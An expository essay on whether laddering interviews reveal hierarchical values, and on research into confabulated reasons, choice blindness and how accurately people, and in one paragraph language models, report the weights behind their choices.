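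Estimates of ρ from small matrices can be biased, so van Rekom and Wierenga also ran a simulation. For each student, they generated 10,000 random matrices with the same row and column totals as her own matrix. Each concept served as a means and as an end as often as she had said, but the links fell in different places. They then compared her number of mutual pairs with the numbers in the random matrices. One student had ten mutual pairs, against an average of 8.84 in her simulations. Her count was not unusual, since 27 percent of her random matrices had ten or more.

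Fifteen students had totals that fitted only one possible matrix, which left 121 to test. Ten of these had significantly more mutual pairs than chance would predict, when about six would be expected to by luck. The evidence for symmetry comes from combining everyone's results, which gave a z-score of 3.22 (p = 0.001), an average excess of only about 0.3 standard deviations per student. So the tendency towards symmetry was weaker than it looks from the 3.3 figure. Still, a group of people with strict hierarchies should have had fewer mutual pairs than chance would predict.

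The second study took place at a Dutch software company. The researchers laddered 25 employees about their work and took 24 concepts from the upper half of the resulting map. Judging every pair in both directions would have taken 552 questions, so they made three questionnaires with eight concepts each, and 146 employees returned one. Average ρ was 1.56, 1.88 and 2.30 in the three versions, so accepting one direction multiplied the odds of accepting the other by roughly 5, 6.5 and 10. The simulation test was significant for all three. In the published journal article, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (2007), van Rekom and Wierenga advised researchers to test for a hierarchy before assuming one.

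### Could a habit of agreeing explain it?

On average, the students accepted 74 percent of the links in the matrix, which is a high rate. People who accept nearly every link will accept many pairs in both directions.

The simulation largely controls for a general readiness to agree. A student who ticked 90 of the 110 cells was compared only with random matrices that also had 90 ticks, so her readiness to agree could not make her look symmetrical. The column totals were fixed too, so a spell of careless ticking in one column could not have that effect either. The test also excluded most of the students who agreed most often. The researchers could not simulate fifteen students, who had accepted both directions for an average of 47 of the 55 pairs.

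It is harder to rule out that students read the question loosely. A student may have ticked "feel fine" as a means to "perform properly" because the two seemed to go together, without thinking about which served which. She would then tick the reverse for the same reason. Fixing the totals doesn't rule this out, because a loose reading affects particular pairs rather than her answers as a whole.

Fixing the totals also hides some of the evidence for a hierarchy. On average, the students said that learning something served 8.7 of the other ten concepts and was served by only 5.7. They said that feeling fine served 7.0 and was served by 8.8. Ninety percent agreed that learning something was a means to feeling fine, and only 42 percent agreed with the reverse. This looks like a hierarchy, at least for that pair, but the imbalance in a student's totals could not count as evidence against symmetry,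 because every random matrix preserved it. In other pairs, neither concept was clearly the means to the other. For example, 93 percent said that feeling fine helps you perform properly, and 96 percent said the reverse.

In both studies, the researchers tested only concepts from the upper part of the ladders. The results give no reason to doubt that the lowest rungs run in one direction, for example from a roomier aircraft towards self-esteem. The problem is with the top rungs, where laddering is supposed to find a person's values.

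None of this refutes the argument that a chain of reasons must end somewhere. A student can agree that feeling fine and working well help each other, and still want to feel fine for its own sake.

### Free talk and forced chains

The form of the interview affects how much of the web a researcher sees. In hard laddering, the respondent must produce one ladder at a time, with each answer more abstract than the last. The boxes and arrows in the weight-loss study are a version of this. In soft laddering, the respondent talks more freely, and the analyst works out the ladders afterward from the respondent's answers.

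Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, used soft laddering with 31 banana farmers in Uganda to find out how they chose where to get planting material. When a farmer gave two reasons for the same preference, the interviewers followed both, and the ladder forked. A row of boxes joined by single arrows would have forced the farmer to pick one reason.

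Soft laddering is therefore less likely to cut off a person's other reasons, but the interviewer still asks only what each thing is good for. Soft laddering also requires more judgment from the analyst. If a farmer mentions yield, then her children, then yield again, the analyst has to decide whether she has described a loop or just repeated herself.

Coding can also change the result. Suppose some farmers want bananas with a dark peel and others want a light one. An analyst can keep the two answers separate or combine them as "peel colour". Kilwinger and van Dam found that combining answers both adds and loses information. A link that only a few people made may become common enough to appear on the map, but the map no longer shows which colour the farmers wanted.

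The same decision can create or hide a loop. Imagine that Anna says honesty lets her friends rely on her, that this keeps the friendships going, and that lasting friendships give her people she can rely on. If the analyst codes both kinds of relying as "reliability", Anna will seem to think that reliability and friendship serve each other, which she didn't say. Some of the loops that van Rekom and Wierenga found in earlier studies could have arisen this way, so those loops are weaker evidence than the students' own matrices.

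Analysts also have to decide whether a link that one farmer makes in three ladders counts once or three times. Kilwinger and van Dam found that software packages differ on this. They recommend counting the people who make a link when the aim is to learn how a product is judged, and counting every mention when the aim is to learn why it is valued. Counting every mention gives a talkative respondent more influence over the map.

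A missing link is just as ambiguous. In one of their examples, one group of farmers says that using less pesticide saves money and is better for health, while another group mentions only the money. The second group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides can harm it, or may be organic farmers who never think about pesticides.

### Whether "why" makes people think abstractly

Ladders about aircraft and ladders about wine coolers can both end at self-esteem. Self-esteem may lie behind both choices, or asking "why?" may lead people towards general answers whatever the subject.

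Freitas, Gollwitzer and Trope (2004), in *The influence of abstract and concrete mindsets on anticipating and guiding others' self-regulatory efforts*, used a series of why-questions to put people in an abstract frame of mind. Students first read an example that led from taking part in the experiment to satisfying a course requirement, passing the course, earning a degree, finding a good job and finally being happy, with each step giving the reason for the one before. They then listed important life goals that better health would serve, and filled in a diagram by answering a why-question at each step. Other students read an example that ran the opposite way, from happiness down to the experiment, and then filled in a diagram about how they would improve their health.

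In a pilot study with 66 people, the researchers scored the wording of the answers, giving low scores to verbs for specific actions and high scores to adjectives. The average score per word was 0.82 after the why-questions and 0.41 after the how-questions. The difference is not surprising, since the why-questions asked for purposes and the how-questions for procedures.

Freitas and colleagues also claimed that the effect carried over to a different subject. After the exercise, 120 students answered questions about a test of social skills for high school pupils. Those who had answered why-questions rated the pupils' likely interest in hearing about their weaknesses at 6.02 out of 9, compared with 5.06 among those who had answered how-questions. The researchers' explanation was that the why-questions had drawn attention to long-term benefits, such as self-improvement, and away from how unpleasant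 criticism is to hear.

If they are right, a laddering interviewer's first chain of why-questions could affect everything that comes after it. A traveller whose answers have just moved from legroom to self-esteem might approach the next topic already thinking about his life goals. But the students had also read an example that ended in happiness and been told to think about life goals, so the why-questions may not explain the whole effect. A later experiment included a group that did neither exercise. On an eight-point scale, where higher scores meant preferring accurate feedback to protecting pupils' self-esteem, the why group averaged 5.24, the how group 4.12 and the group with no exercise 4.74. The group with no exercise did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the how-questions may have contributed as much to the gap between the why and how groups as the why-questions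 did.

The experiments belong to research on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less like themselves, or less likely to happen. The theory has been challenged in recent years. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 78 laboratories asked 11,775 participants to choose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions. For example, locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

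People who imagined doing these things next year chose, on average, 0.32 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. That is 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, which had 32 participants. The effect was 0.04 for distance in space, compared with 0.55 originally, and 0.03 for likelihood. Participants described people unlike themselves less abstractly, the reverse of the prediction, because the abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering. This effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that.

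Critics replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants had been inattentive, that some translations had changed the meaning of the materials, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. They found an effect of distance in time both when they reanalysed some of the data and when they ran a new study. They may be right about the details, but the multi-lab result is not the only evidence against construal level theory. In *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a talk at a 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, researchers reported that they had repeated twenty randomly selected studies with samples 2.5 times the original size, and that nineteen failed to replicate.

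The multi-lab experiment varied distance and did not use why-questions, so it does not directly contradict Freitas and colleagues. A closer comparison is *Validating Measures of Mental Abstraction*, in which researchers told 2,225 people to think about something in abstract or concrete terms. The instruction clearly affected which descriptions people chose for actions such as locking a door, but it had no detectable effect on five of the seven measures. People can evidently describe an action more abstractly when prompted, and "why is that important?" is such a prompt. It is much less certain that the effect spreads to unrelated topics, as Freitas and colleagues claimed.

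The first effect alone is a problem for laddering. If why-questions produce general answers, most ladders will go from the particular to the general whether or not the respondent's values are arranged that way.

### What a network is still good for

Van Rekom and Wierenga thought researchers should keep using laddering because it was good at getting people to put into words what they normally take for granted, and at finding which ideas a person connects. They advised paying less attention to the top of the map and more to the concepts with the most links in either direction, which they called the most central.

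They had some evidence for this. The students in the first study also rated the importance of each concept from 1 to 7. Importance correlated with a concept's centrality at 0.74, but hardly at all with its level on the map from the original interviews (−0.09). "Get far in your career" was near the top of the map, but the students rated it the least important of the eleven concepts. "Be motivated" was lower down, but it was the most central concept and among the more important ones.

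The comparison is a little unfair, because the importance ratings and the centrality scores came from the same students, whereas the map came from twenty others. But the number of times those twenty mentioned a concept as an end had a correlation of 0.60 with its importance rating. So the interviews contained information about what mattered to students in general, but a concept's height on the ladder was a poor guide to it. With only eleven concepts, none of these figures is precise.

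The links can also be useful, since Pieters and colleagues found that the links students made between their goals helped explain how much they cared about losing weight, beyond what the goals alone explained. As in van Rekom and Wierenga's data, the most abstract goals did not have the most links. Happiness and a long life were the most abstract but had few links, while self-esteem, in the middle of the order, had the most.

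This also suggests how asking why for too long can mislead. Van Rekom and Wierenga speculated that a ladder will tend to reach the most central concept early, because so many links lead there. If the interviewer keeps asking why, the next answer has to lead away from that concept, though the respondent may already have named what matters most to her.

A network could show that honesty, friendship and company are closely connected for Anna without showing which she would keep if she had to choose. The number of connections also wouldn't show whether she values something for its own sake, since she might care about honesty for itself and link it to very little else. But an advertiser, or a friend trying to understand her, could learn a good deal from the connections alone. An interviewer who also needs to know their direction can ask. For example, after Anna says that honesty keeps her friendships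 going, the interviewer could ask whether the friendships also help her to be honest.

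## Confabulated reasons

Asking Anna about both directions would give the interviewer a fuller account of her values, but the account would still rely on Anna's own explanations. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which people readily gave reasons for their choices that, as far as the researchers could tell, were wrong. Anna's explanation of her honesty could be wrong in the same way.

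Confabulation is giving a sincere account of one's reasons without realising that it is ill-grounded. It is easy to confuse with lying or with an ordinary error. Suppose a man has just bought a coat, and when a friend asks why he chose it, he says it was the cheapest. If he knows that he chose it because his brother has the same one, he is lying. If he did choose it for its price but had misread the label, he is mistaken about the coat, though his account of his reason is correct. He might add that he can also wear the coat to funerals, which has only just occurred to him. Adding a new reason in this way is construction, and there is nothing wrong with it unless he claims to have thought of funerals in the shop.

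Suppose a man is asked why he bought a coat, and he mentions the price. He is confabulating if a sales assistant's flattery persuaded him, he doesn't know that it did, and he mentions the price because people often buy coats for that reason. He would have given the same answer whatever had persuaded him, so the answer doesn't show why he bought the coat.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They began by observing that someone who has just remembered their mother's maiden name can't say how they did it, but has plenty to say about why they like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people know no more about the process that led them to like the friend than about the one that retrieved the name.

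Nisbett and Wilson base their argument on experiments in which researchers know that something influenced people because those exposed to it behaved differently from those who weren't. They say that people asked for their reasons don't mention this influence, and deny it if the researcher suggests it. They also say that outsiders who have only read a description of the situation give much the same explanations as the people who were in it. They inferred that both groups rely on the same common beliefs about causes. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that none of his worst enemies had been there. On this view, even a correct explanation is no evidence of introspection if an outsider could have given it.

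In the best-known experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone said no when asked whether it might have had an effect.

Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", before asking them to name things such as a detergent, for which the expected answer was Tide. Across eight sets of words, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Students explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it, rather than by citing the word pairs. In another study, students read a scene from a John Updike novel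 in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect.

The comparison with outsiders comes mainly from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Depending on the version, the file might mention that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some of the women also expected to meet her. All of them rated her in four ways and said how much each of these five factors had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, said how such factors would affect them.

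For the ratings of how likeable she was, the readers' explanations correlated at 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses and at −0.31 with the facts' real effects. For intelligence, the readers were almost exactly right (0.94), but so were the outsiders (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson thought this was because everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence.

They acknowledged several weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' explanations. Some people may also have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They accepted that a person knows what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans to do, and usually knows these things better than an observer does.

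### Was position really the reason?

In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied that the position of the stockings probably did not directly lead people to choose them. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, explain how position could have affected the choice indirectly. People usually look along a row from left to right, and these passers-by did. Suppose each of them compared every pair with the one before and switched to the new pair unless it was worse. With identical stockings, that rule always ends at the pair on the far right. Position matters only because it sets the order of the comparisons. In Newell and Shanks's analogy, a woman sees one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last, and nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

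If this is what happened, the passers-by were right to deny that position had influenced their choice. Their own explanation is harder to defend, because the rule covers both quality and what to do in a tie, and they seem to have mentioned only quality. Perhaps they came to believe that the last pair was better. In that case they were wrong about the stockings, like the man who misread the label, but reported their reason correctly. The experiment can't settle this because the interviewers never asked how people had compared the stockings.

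The word-pair study shows that some of the students' explanations left something out, but not which ones. If the memorised words raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway. For those students, "my mother uses Tide" may well be the true explanation.

How researchers ask also matters. According to Newell and Shanks, a fair test of what people know about their reasons should come as soon as possible after the choice, give people the same cues they had when choosing, ask about the influence that actually affected their choice, and keep embarrassment from distorting their answers. They draw partly on Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1980s that verbal reports can be good evidence when researchers collect them properly. The stocking interviewers asked promptly, but their question about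 position may have concerned the wrong influence, and the worried glances suggest that people found it awkward to say yes.

The comparison with outsiders is also weaker than it first appeared. The correlations for the job applicant are based on averages across only five facts, so a figure such as −0.31 could easily have been different. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers did have some access to their reasons. Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers did. Even if the two groups agreed, this would be weak evidence that people are guessing at their own reasons when the common explanation is also the true one. For example, a stranger might correctly guess that Anna avoids a colleague because he is rude to her, but Anna could still know that this is her reason.

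The dispute continues. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. On the other side, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and have mistaken reasoning or looking back for introspection. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it is little help to a laddering interviewer, who asks about a choice after it is made and so must rely on the respondent's memory and reasoning.

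A philosopher's commentary, published alongside Newell and Shanks's paper, makes a simpler objection. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer any of them and could not have found one by looking inward. Judging introspection by this case is like judging colour vision in the dark. A better study would test people who do have a reason, but the researcher would need to know what that reason is, and it is hard to see how they could.

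Anna has presumably had reasons for being honest, so the stocking study is a poor guide to her. It applies better to the man in the laddering manual who bought 12-ounce bottles "out of habit". If he had no reason for choosing that size, an interviewer who kept asking for one could still expect a plausible answer.

### Swapped faces

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they rarely show that a particular person's explanation was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show this.

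Researchers showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter instead passed over a copy of the photograph the participant had rejected, which had been hidden behind the chosen one.

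The researchers counted a swap as detected at the time if the participant gave any sign that something was wrong. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. They counted correct picks even from people who had also picked unswapped photographs. Participants detected 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent by all the measures combined. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to spot. People who could look as long as they liked detected somewhat more of the swaps than those who had two or five seconds.

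Most participants who missed a swap then explained a choice they had not made. Some named a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. The researchers called the failure to notice a change in the outcome of a choice "choice blindness". Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

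The trick explains only why these participants were wrong about which photograph they had chosen. A woman who chose a blonde but says she chose the face for its dark hair is also wrong about her own past thinking. Her reason is confabulated, because dark hair cannot have attracted her to a blonde.

### Swapped opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick on moral opinions, which matter more to people than a stranger's photograph does. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it was wrong to hide immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave.

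Some of the text of the statements on the first page was on a slip of paper that covered different wording. When a participant folded the page back over the clipboard, the slip stuck to the other side and exposed this wording, which reversed two of the statements. The participant's marks stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

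Participants corrected about 41 percent of the reversed statements immediately, typically saying that they must have misread the question. Including later reports that something had felt wrong, the total was just under half. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. The researchers gave transcripts of the explanations to three people who didn't know the original ratings. For 53 percent of participants, all three agreed that the person had clearly argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

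People were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

Detection rates vary from study to study. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), magicians interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before a presidential election, and the participants detected 40 percent of the swaps. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants corrected 61 percent of their altered answers, although 72 percent of participants missed at least one.

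To prevent misunderstandings, Hall and colleagues' interviewers summed up each rating in a question, such as "so you do agree that...?" This also made the reversed answers more convincing, because a participant now had both her own pen mark and the interviewer's summary as evidence of what she thought. Trusting this evidence was reasonable, since the wording of a questionnaire doesn't normally change after someone fills it in. Laddering interviewers also repeat answers back to people. If an interviewer turned Anna's "they can rely on me" into "so you're afraid of letting people down", she might accept the new version and start defending it.

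### What swapped answers show about ordinary ones

Johansson and colleagues compared people's explanations for swapped faces with their explanations for faces they had really chosen. The two sets were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. People reflected on their own choice, for instance by questioning their motives, more often after a swap, but in only 5 percent of those explanations. The researchers mention a radical conclusion, that confabulation may be the norm and that anyone who believes an explanation is truthful should have to show that it is.

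The similarity between the reasons people give for choices they made and for choices they didn't make isn't enough to show that both are confabulated. A man who remembers his fifth birthday may describe it as confidently as a man who has only heard about his from his parents, but the first man's account still comes from memory. A few participants in the face experiment must have kept something of their original reasons, because the reasons they gave fitted only the photograph they had first chosen. For example, they mentioned a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

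A more modest worry is that people explain swapped and unswapped choices in the same way, by looking at the photograph in their hand and naming something attractive about it. When the photograph hasn't been swapped, this method will often give the right answer, because what looks attractive now is probably what looked attractive a moment ago. But the answer would be ill-grounded, since the method would have produced one just as easily for the other face. The experiments give some reason to think that people often work this way, but they don't show how often, because the researchers couldn't tell which explanations of unswapped choices were truthful and which were confabulated.

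The results probably apply best to choices that people don't care much about. People who miss a swap are more likely to have had a mild preference, which may leave them little to remember. If an interviewer reversed Anna's view of honesty with friends, she would probably object. Her account of why she holds that view could be much easier to alter, but neither experiment tested this, because both swapped the choice or opinion rather than the reason.

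### Whether silence hides detection

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed some swaps but kept quiet out of politeness. In the face experiment, the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical study to participants who had reported nothing, and 84 percent said they would have noticed. Many were then amazed to learn that they had just been in such a study. Hall and colleagues add that correcting a questionnaire is easy, because everyone has ticked a wrong box at some point. These points are fairly persuasive, though interviewers can't identify someone who felt a moment's unease and forgot it.

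Rieznik and colleagues looked for signs of such unease in an online version of their study. They reversed two of each participant's answers and asked how confident the participant was in those two and in two unaltered answers. Of the 816 people who corrected neither reversal, 60 percent were less confident in both reversed answers than in either unaltered one. About one in six would show that pattern by chance.

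The reversed answers always sat close to the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure, which could partly explain the lower confidence. But average confidence was still lower for undetected reversals (74 out of 100) than for unaltered answers at about the same place on the scale (80). The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception", but the figures don't require that interpretation. A person who opposes a policy will feel less sure of an answer that mildly supports it, whether or not she has unconsciously noticed the swap. Either way, her original opinion still had some effect, so her failure to report the swap didn't mean that she had never had one. The online study collected confidence ratings but not reasons, and nobody knows whether people who argue aloud for a reversed answer feel the same doubt.

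Hall and colleagues' results also bear on Haidt's view that feelings come first in moral judgement. Their participants did produce reasoning after the fact. But if a gut feeling had settled their opinions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them, and about half the time participants didn't say that anything felt wrong.

### Causal reports or justifications

All of this assumes that someone who answers "why did you choose that?" is reporting what caused the choice, but she may only be giving reasons in its favor. If so, a passer-by who praises the weave of the stockings is justifying her choice, and her answer is good if the weave is good, whatever caused her to reach to the right. The commentary on Newell and Shanks mentions philosophers, among them Simon Blackburn and John McDowell, who hold that explaining an action by someone's beliefs and desires differs from giving its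 causes and doesn't depend on any particular account of those causes. The commentary takes the opposite view, that experiments could in principle show our everyday explanations to be false.

The experiments contain both justifications and claims about causes. "She has a nice smile" is a good reason to favour a face, and a participant who means only that hasn't confabulated. "I chose her because she smiled" is usually a claim about the past, and it can be false if the faces have been swapped. The passers-by who denied that position had affected their choice were plainly talking about causes, since an item's position wouldn't justify choosing it.

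An interviewer can often tell what kind of reason a person has given by asking whether they would have made the same choice without the feature they mentioned. If they say yes, the feature was only a justification. If they say no, they are claiming that the feature affected their choice, and that claim can be wrong.

A theory by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would explain why people find justifications so easily. As Hall and colleagues summarise it, reasoning is mainly a means of convincing others that the conclusion one has already reached is correct. If so, people should be quick to find support for whatever they take their own position to be, as the participants who defended reversed opinions were. The theory also suggests that a person asked for a reason will look for one that her listener would accept. Anna, for example, might tell a laddering interviewer about loneliness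 and her employer about trust.

But the theory doesn't show whether her reasons are true. The reason that motivated a person is often the most convincing one she has, and a listener who knows her well can tell if she invents another. A speaker who wants to be believed therefore has some incentive to be accurate.

### From one question to several

Most of these studies asked people for their reasons only once. The passers-by explained their choice of stockings and answered a question about position. Johansson's participants explained each face and moved on to the next. No one asked why a nice smile mattered, and then why that mattered. The idea that confabulation builds up over a why-ladder is therefore an inference. Each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake could carry through to the top. But the higher questions are less about a particular choice. When Anna says why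 friendship matters to her, she may not be claiming that it influenced her on any occasion, so there is less for her to get wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment that did involve several questions in a row. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a fake pill, told them it would cause palpitations and trembling, and then gave them electric shocks of increasing strength. These people put up with four times as much current as others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. When an interviewer asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to shocks. The interviewer then asked about the pill more and more directly, and finally explained the whole theory. Even then, only three of the twelve people interviewed reported having blamed the pill. The others typically said the theory was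 interesting and probably true of many people, but not of them.

In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, people said it had just dawned on them, and one participant, a psychology professor, described monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent probing, a little under a third mentioned Maier's hint.

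Another of Maier's findings casts doubt on whether the repeated questions worked. Before the real hint, he had shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped them and the real one had not.

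## When people report their reasons accurately

The passers-by who chose between identical stockings had no good reason for their choices. To find out how accurately people report the reasons they do have, a researcher needs evidence besides their own accounts, such as a long series of choices. If a woman repeatedly gives up a good kitchen to get a larger home, size evidently matters more to her. A researcher can then ask her how much each mattered and check her answer against her choices.

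### Working out what mattered

In the simplest model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight, which stands for how much she cares about it. She multiplies an option's score on each attribute by the weight and adds up the results. With n attributes, the value of option A is:

V(A) = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + ... + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

Here w<sub>1</sub> is the weight of the first attribute and x<sub>1</sub> is A's score on it. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two flats, with these invented weights and scores:

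| Attribute | Ruth's weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Quietness | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Flat A is worth (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.83 to her, and flat B is worth 0.65, so she should take flat A. If she had given size a weight of 0.3 and quietness 0.8, flat B would have been worth more, at 0.90 to flat A's 0.48.

A researcher sees only the choices and has to work backwards to the weights. One choice fits many different sets of weights, but after dozens of choices most of those sets will have made wrong predictions. People are also inconsistent, so the model usually gives only the probability that someone will choose A over B:

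P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(V(A) − V(B))</sup>)

The higher β is, the more closely the person's choices follow the values. If β is 5, Ruth will choose flat A about 71 percent of the time. The researcher looks for the weights and the β that best fit all her choices.

Now suppose Ruth reports weights of 0.6 for size, 0.5 for quietness and 0.1 for the kitchen. The correlation between her reported weights and the true ones is 0.84. She has the order right, but she understates how much size matters compared with quietness. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so hers would have been 1 if she had reported half of each true weight. Researchers therefore sometimes also calculate the average gap between the two sets of weights, which for Ruth is 0.13.

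Some people choose by a single attribute, some count every attribute they care about equally, and some notice only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. If Ruth counted her three attributes equally, she would choose flat B. A researcher who assumes the wrong method may get her weights wrong, and then her report can look inaccurate even if it is accurate.

### Homes and film trailers

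Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that earlier studies made this mistake by assuming everyone used the full weighted sum. In their own experiments, they fitted six models to each person's choices, one for the weighted sum and five for combinations of the shortcuts. Only about 40 percent of people seemed to use the full weighted sum.

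Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Those who chose films had to watch the trailer of one of their choices at the end. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut.

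The five studies included 1,144 people from samples representative of the United States in age, race and gender. In the two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. For films it averaged 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, and they could get a correlation close to 1 just by naming it. Excluding people who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

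People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 and 36 percent of those choosing homes, and 47 percent of those choosing films, were right about all three shortcuts, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues told 147 decision scientists about the study of homes. The scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and the highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80.

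Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain themselves no better than outsiders do, so Morris and colleagues also recruited observers. Each observer saw all 100 choices one earlier participant had made and earned more money for describing that person's weights more accurately. This was a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose outsiders knew only the general situation. The observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the people who had made the choices.

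So people knew something about their choices that an observer couldn't learn from the choices alone. They may have noticed their own thinking as they chose, or they may have already known what they like, as Ruth might know from years of living in cramped flats that she hates them. Morris and colleagues doubt that such background knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. A laddering interviewer has little need to settle this, because Ruth isn't confabulating even if she relies on what she already knew about herself when she says she chose the flat for its size.

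Experiments on language models raise the same question, even though the researchers know the true weights. In work that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews, researchers gave two models new preferences by training them on choices that followed random weights, without ever showing them the weights. The models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have worked out random weights from common sense, but the training may have stored a fact about their preferences, which they then retrieved without monitoring how they made each decision. After further training on accurate reports, the models reached correlations that *Self-Interpretability* (2025) compares to those of people in the study of homes.

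The human results have limits too. People rarely see homes as tables of nine attributes, and someone who makes 100 similar choices in a row may settle on a rule that is easy to report. The researchers also excluded 16 to 22 percent of the people in each of the first three studies, some for misunderstanding the questions or giving incoherent answers, which may have raised the average accuracy. Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so an interviewer can't identify the accurate ones by asking how insightful they are.

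### Why other studies find less accuracy

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a shorter test. People made 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and then said what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. These percentages had an average correlation of 0.54 with the weights estimated from their choices. In a second study, with 825 people, the average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners.

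These figures measure something different from the 0.80 figure, though they look much worse. Morris and colleagues checked how well each person's report matched her own nine weights. Cash and Oppenheimer checked, for one attribute at a time, whether the people who gave it more weight than others also reported giving it more weight. For example, if everyone cares most about size and least about the kitchen, and reports this correctly, each person's report will match her own weights well, even if the people who care unusually strongly about size don't know they are unusual.

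Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of the weights, so even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to the percentages they had reported. The simulated people's correlations were 0.59 to 0.65, and the real people's correlations were significantly lower only for homes.

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), the same researchers asked people to choose schools for their children. Average correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for simulated people with perfect self-knowledge. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. If people had followed their reported weights, they would have chosen a different school in 16 to 21 percent of cases.

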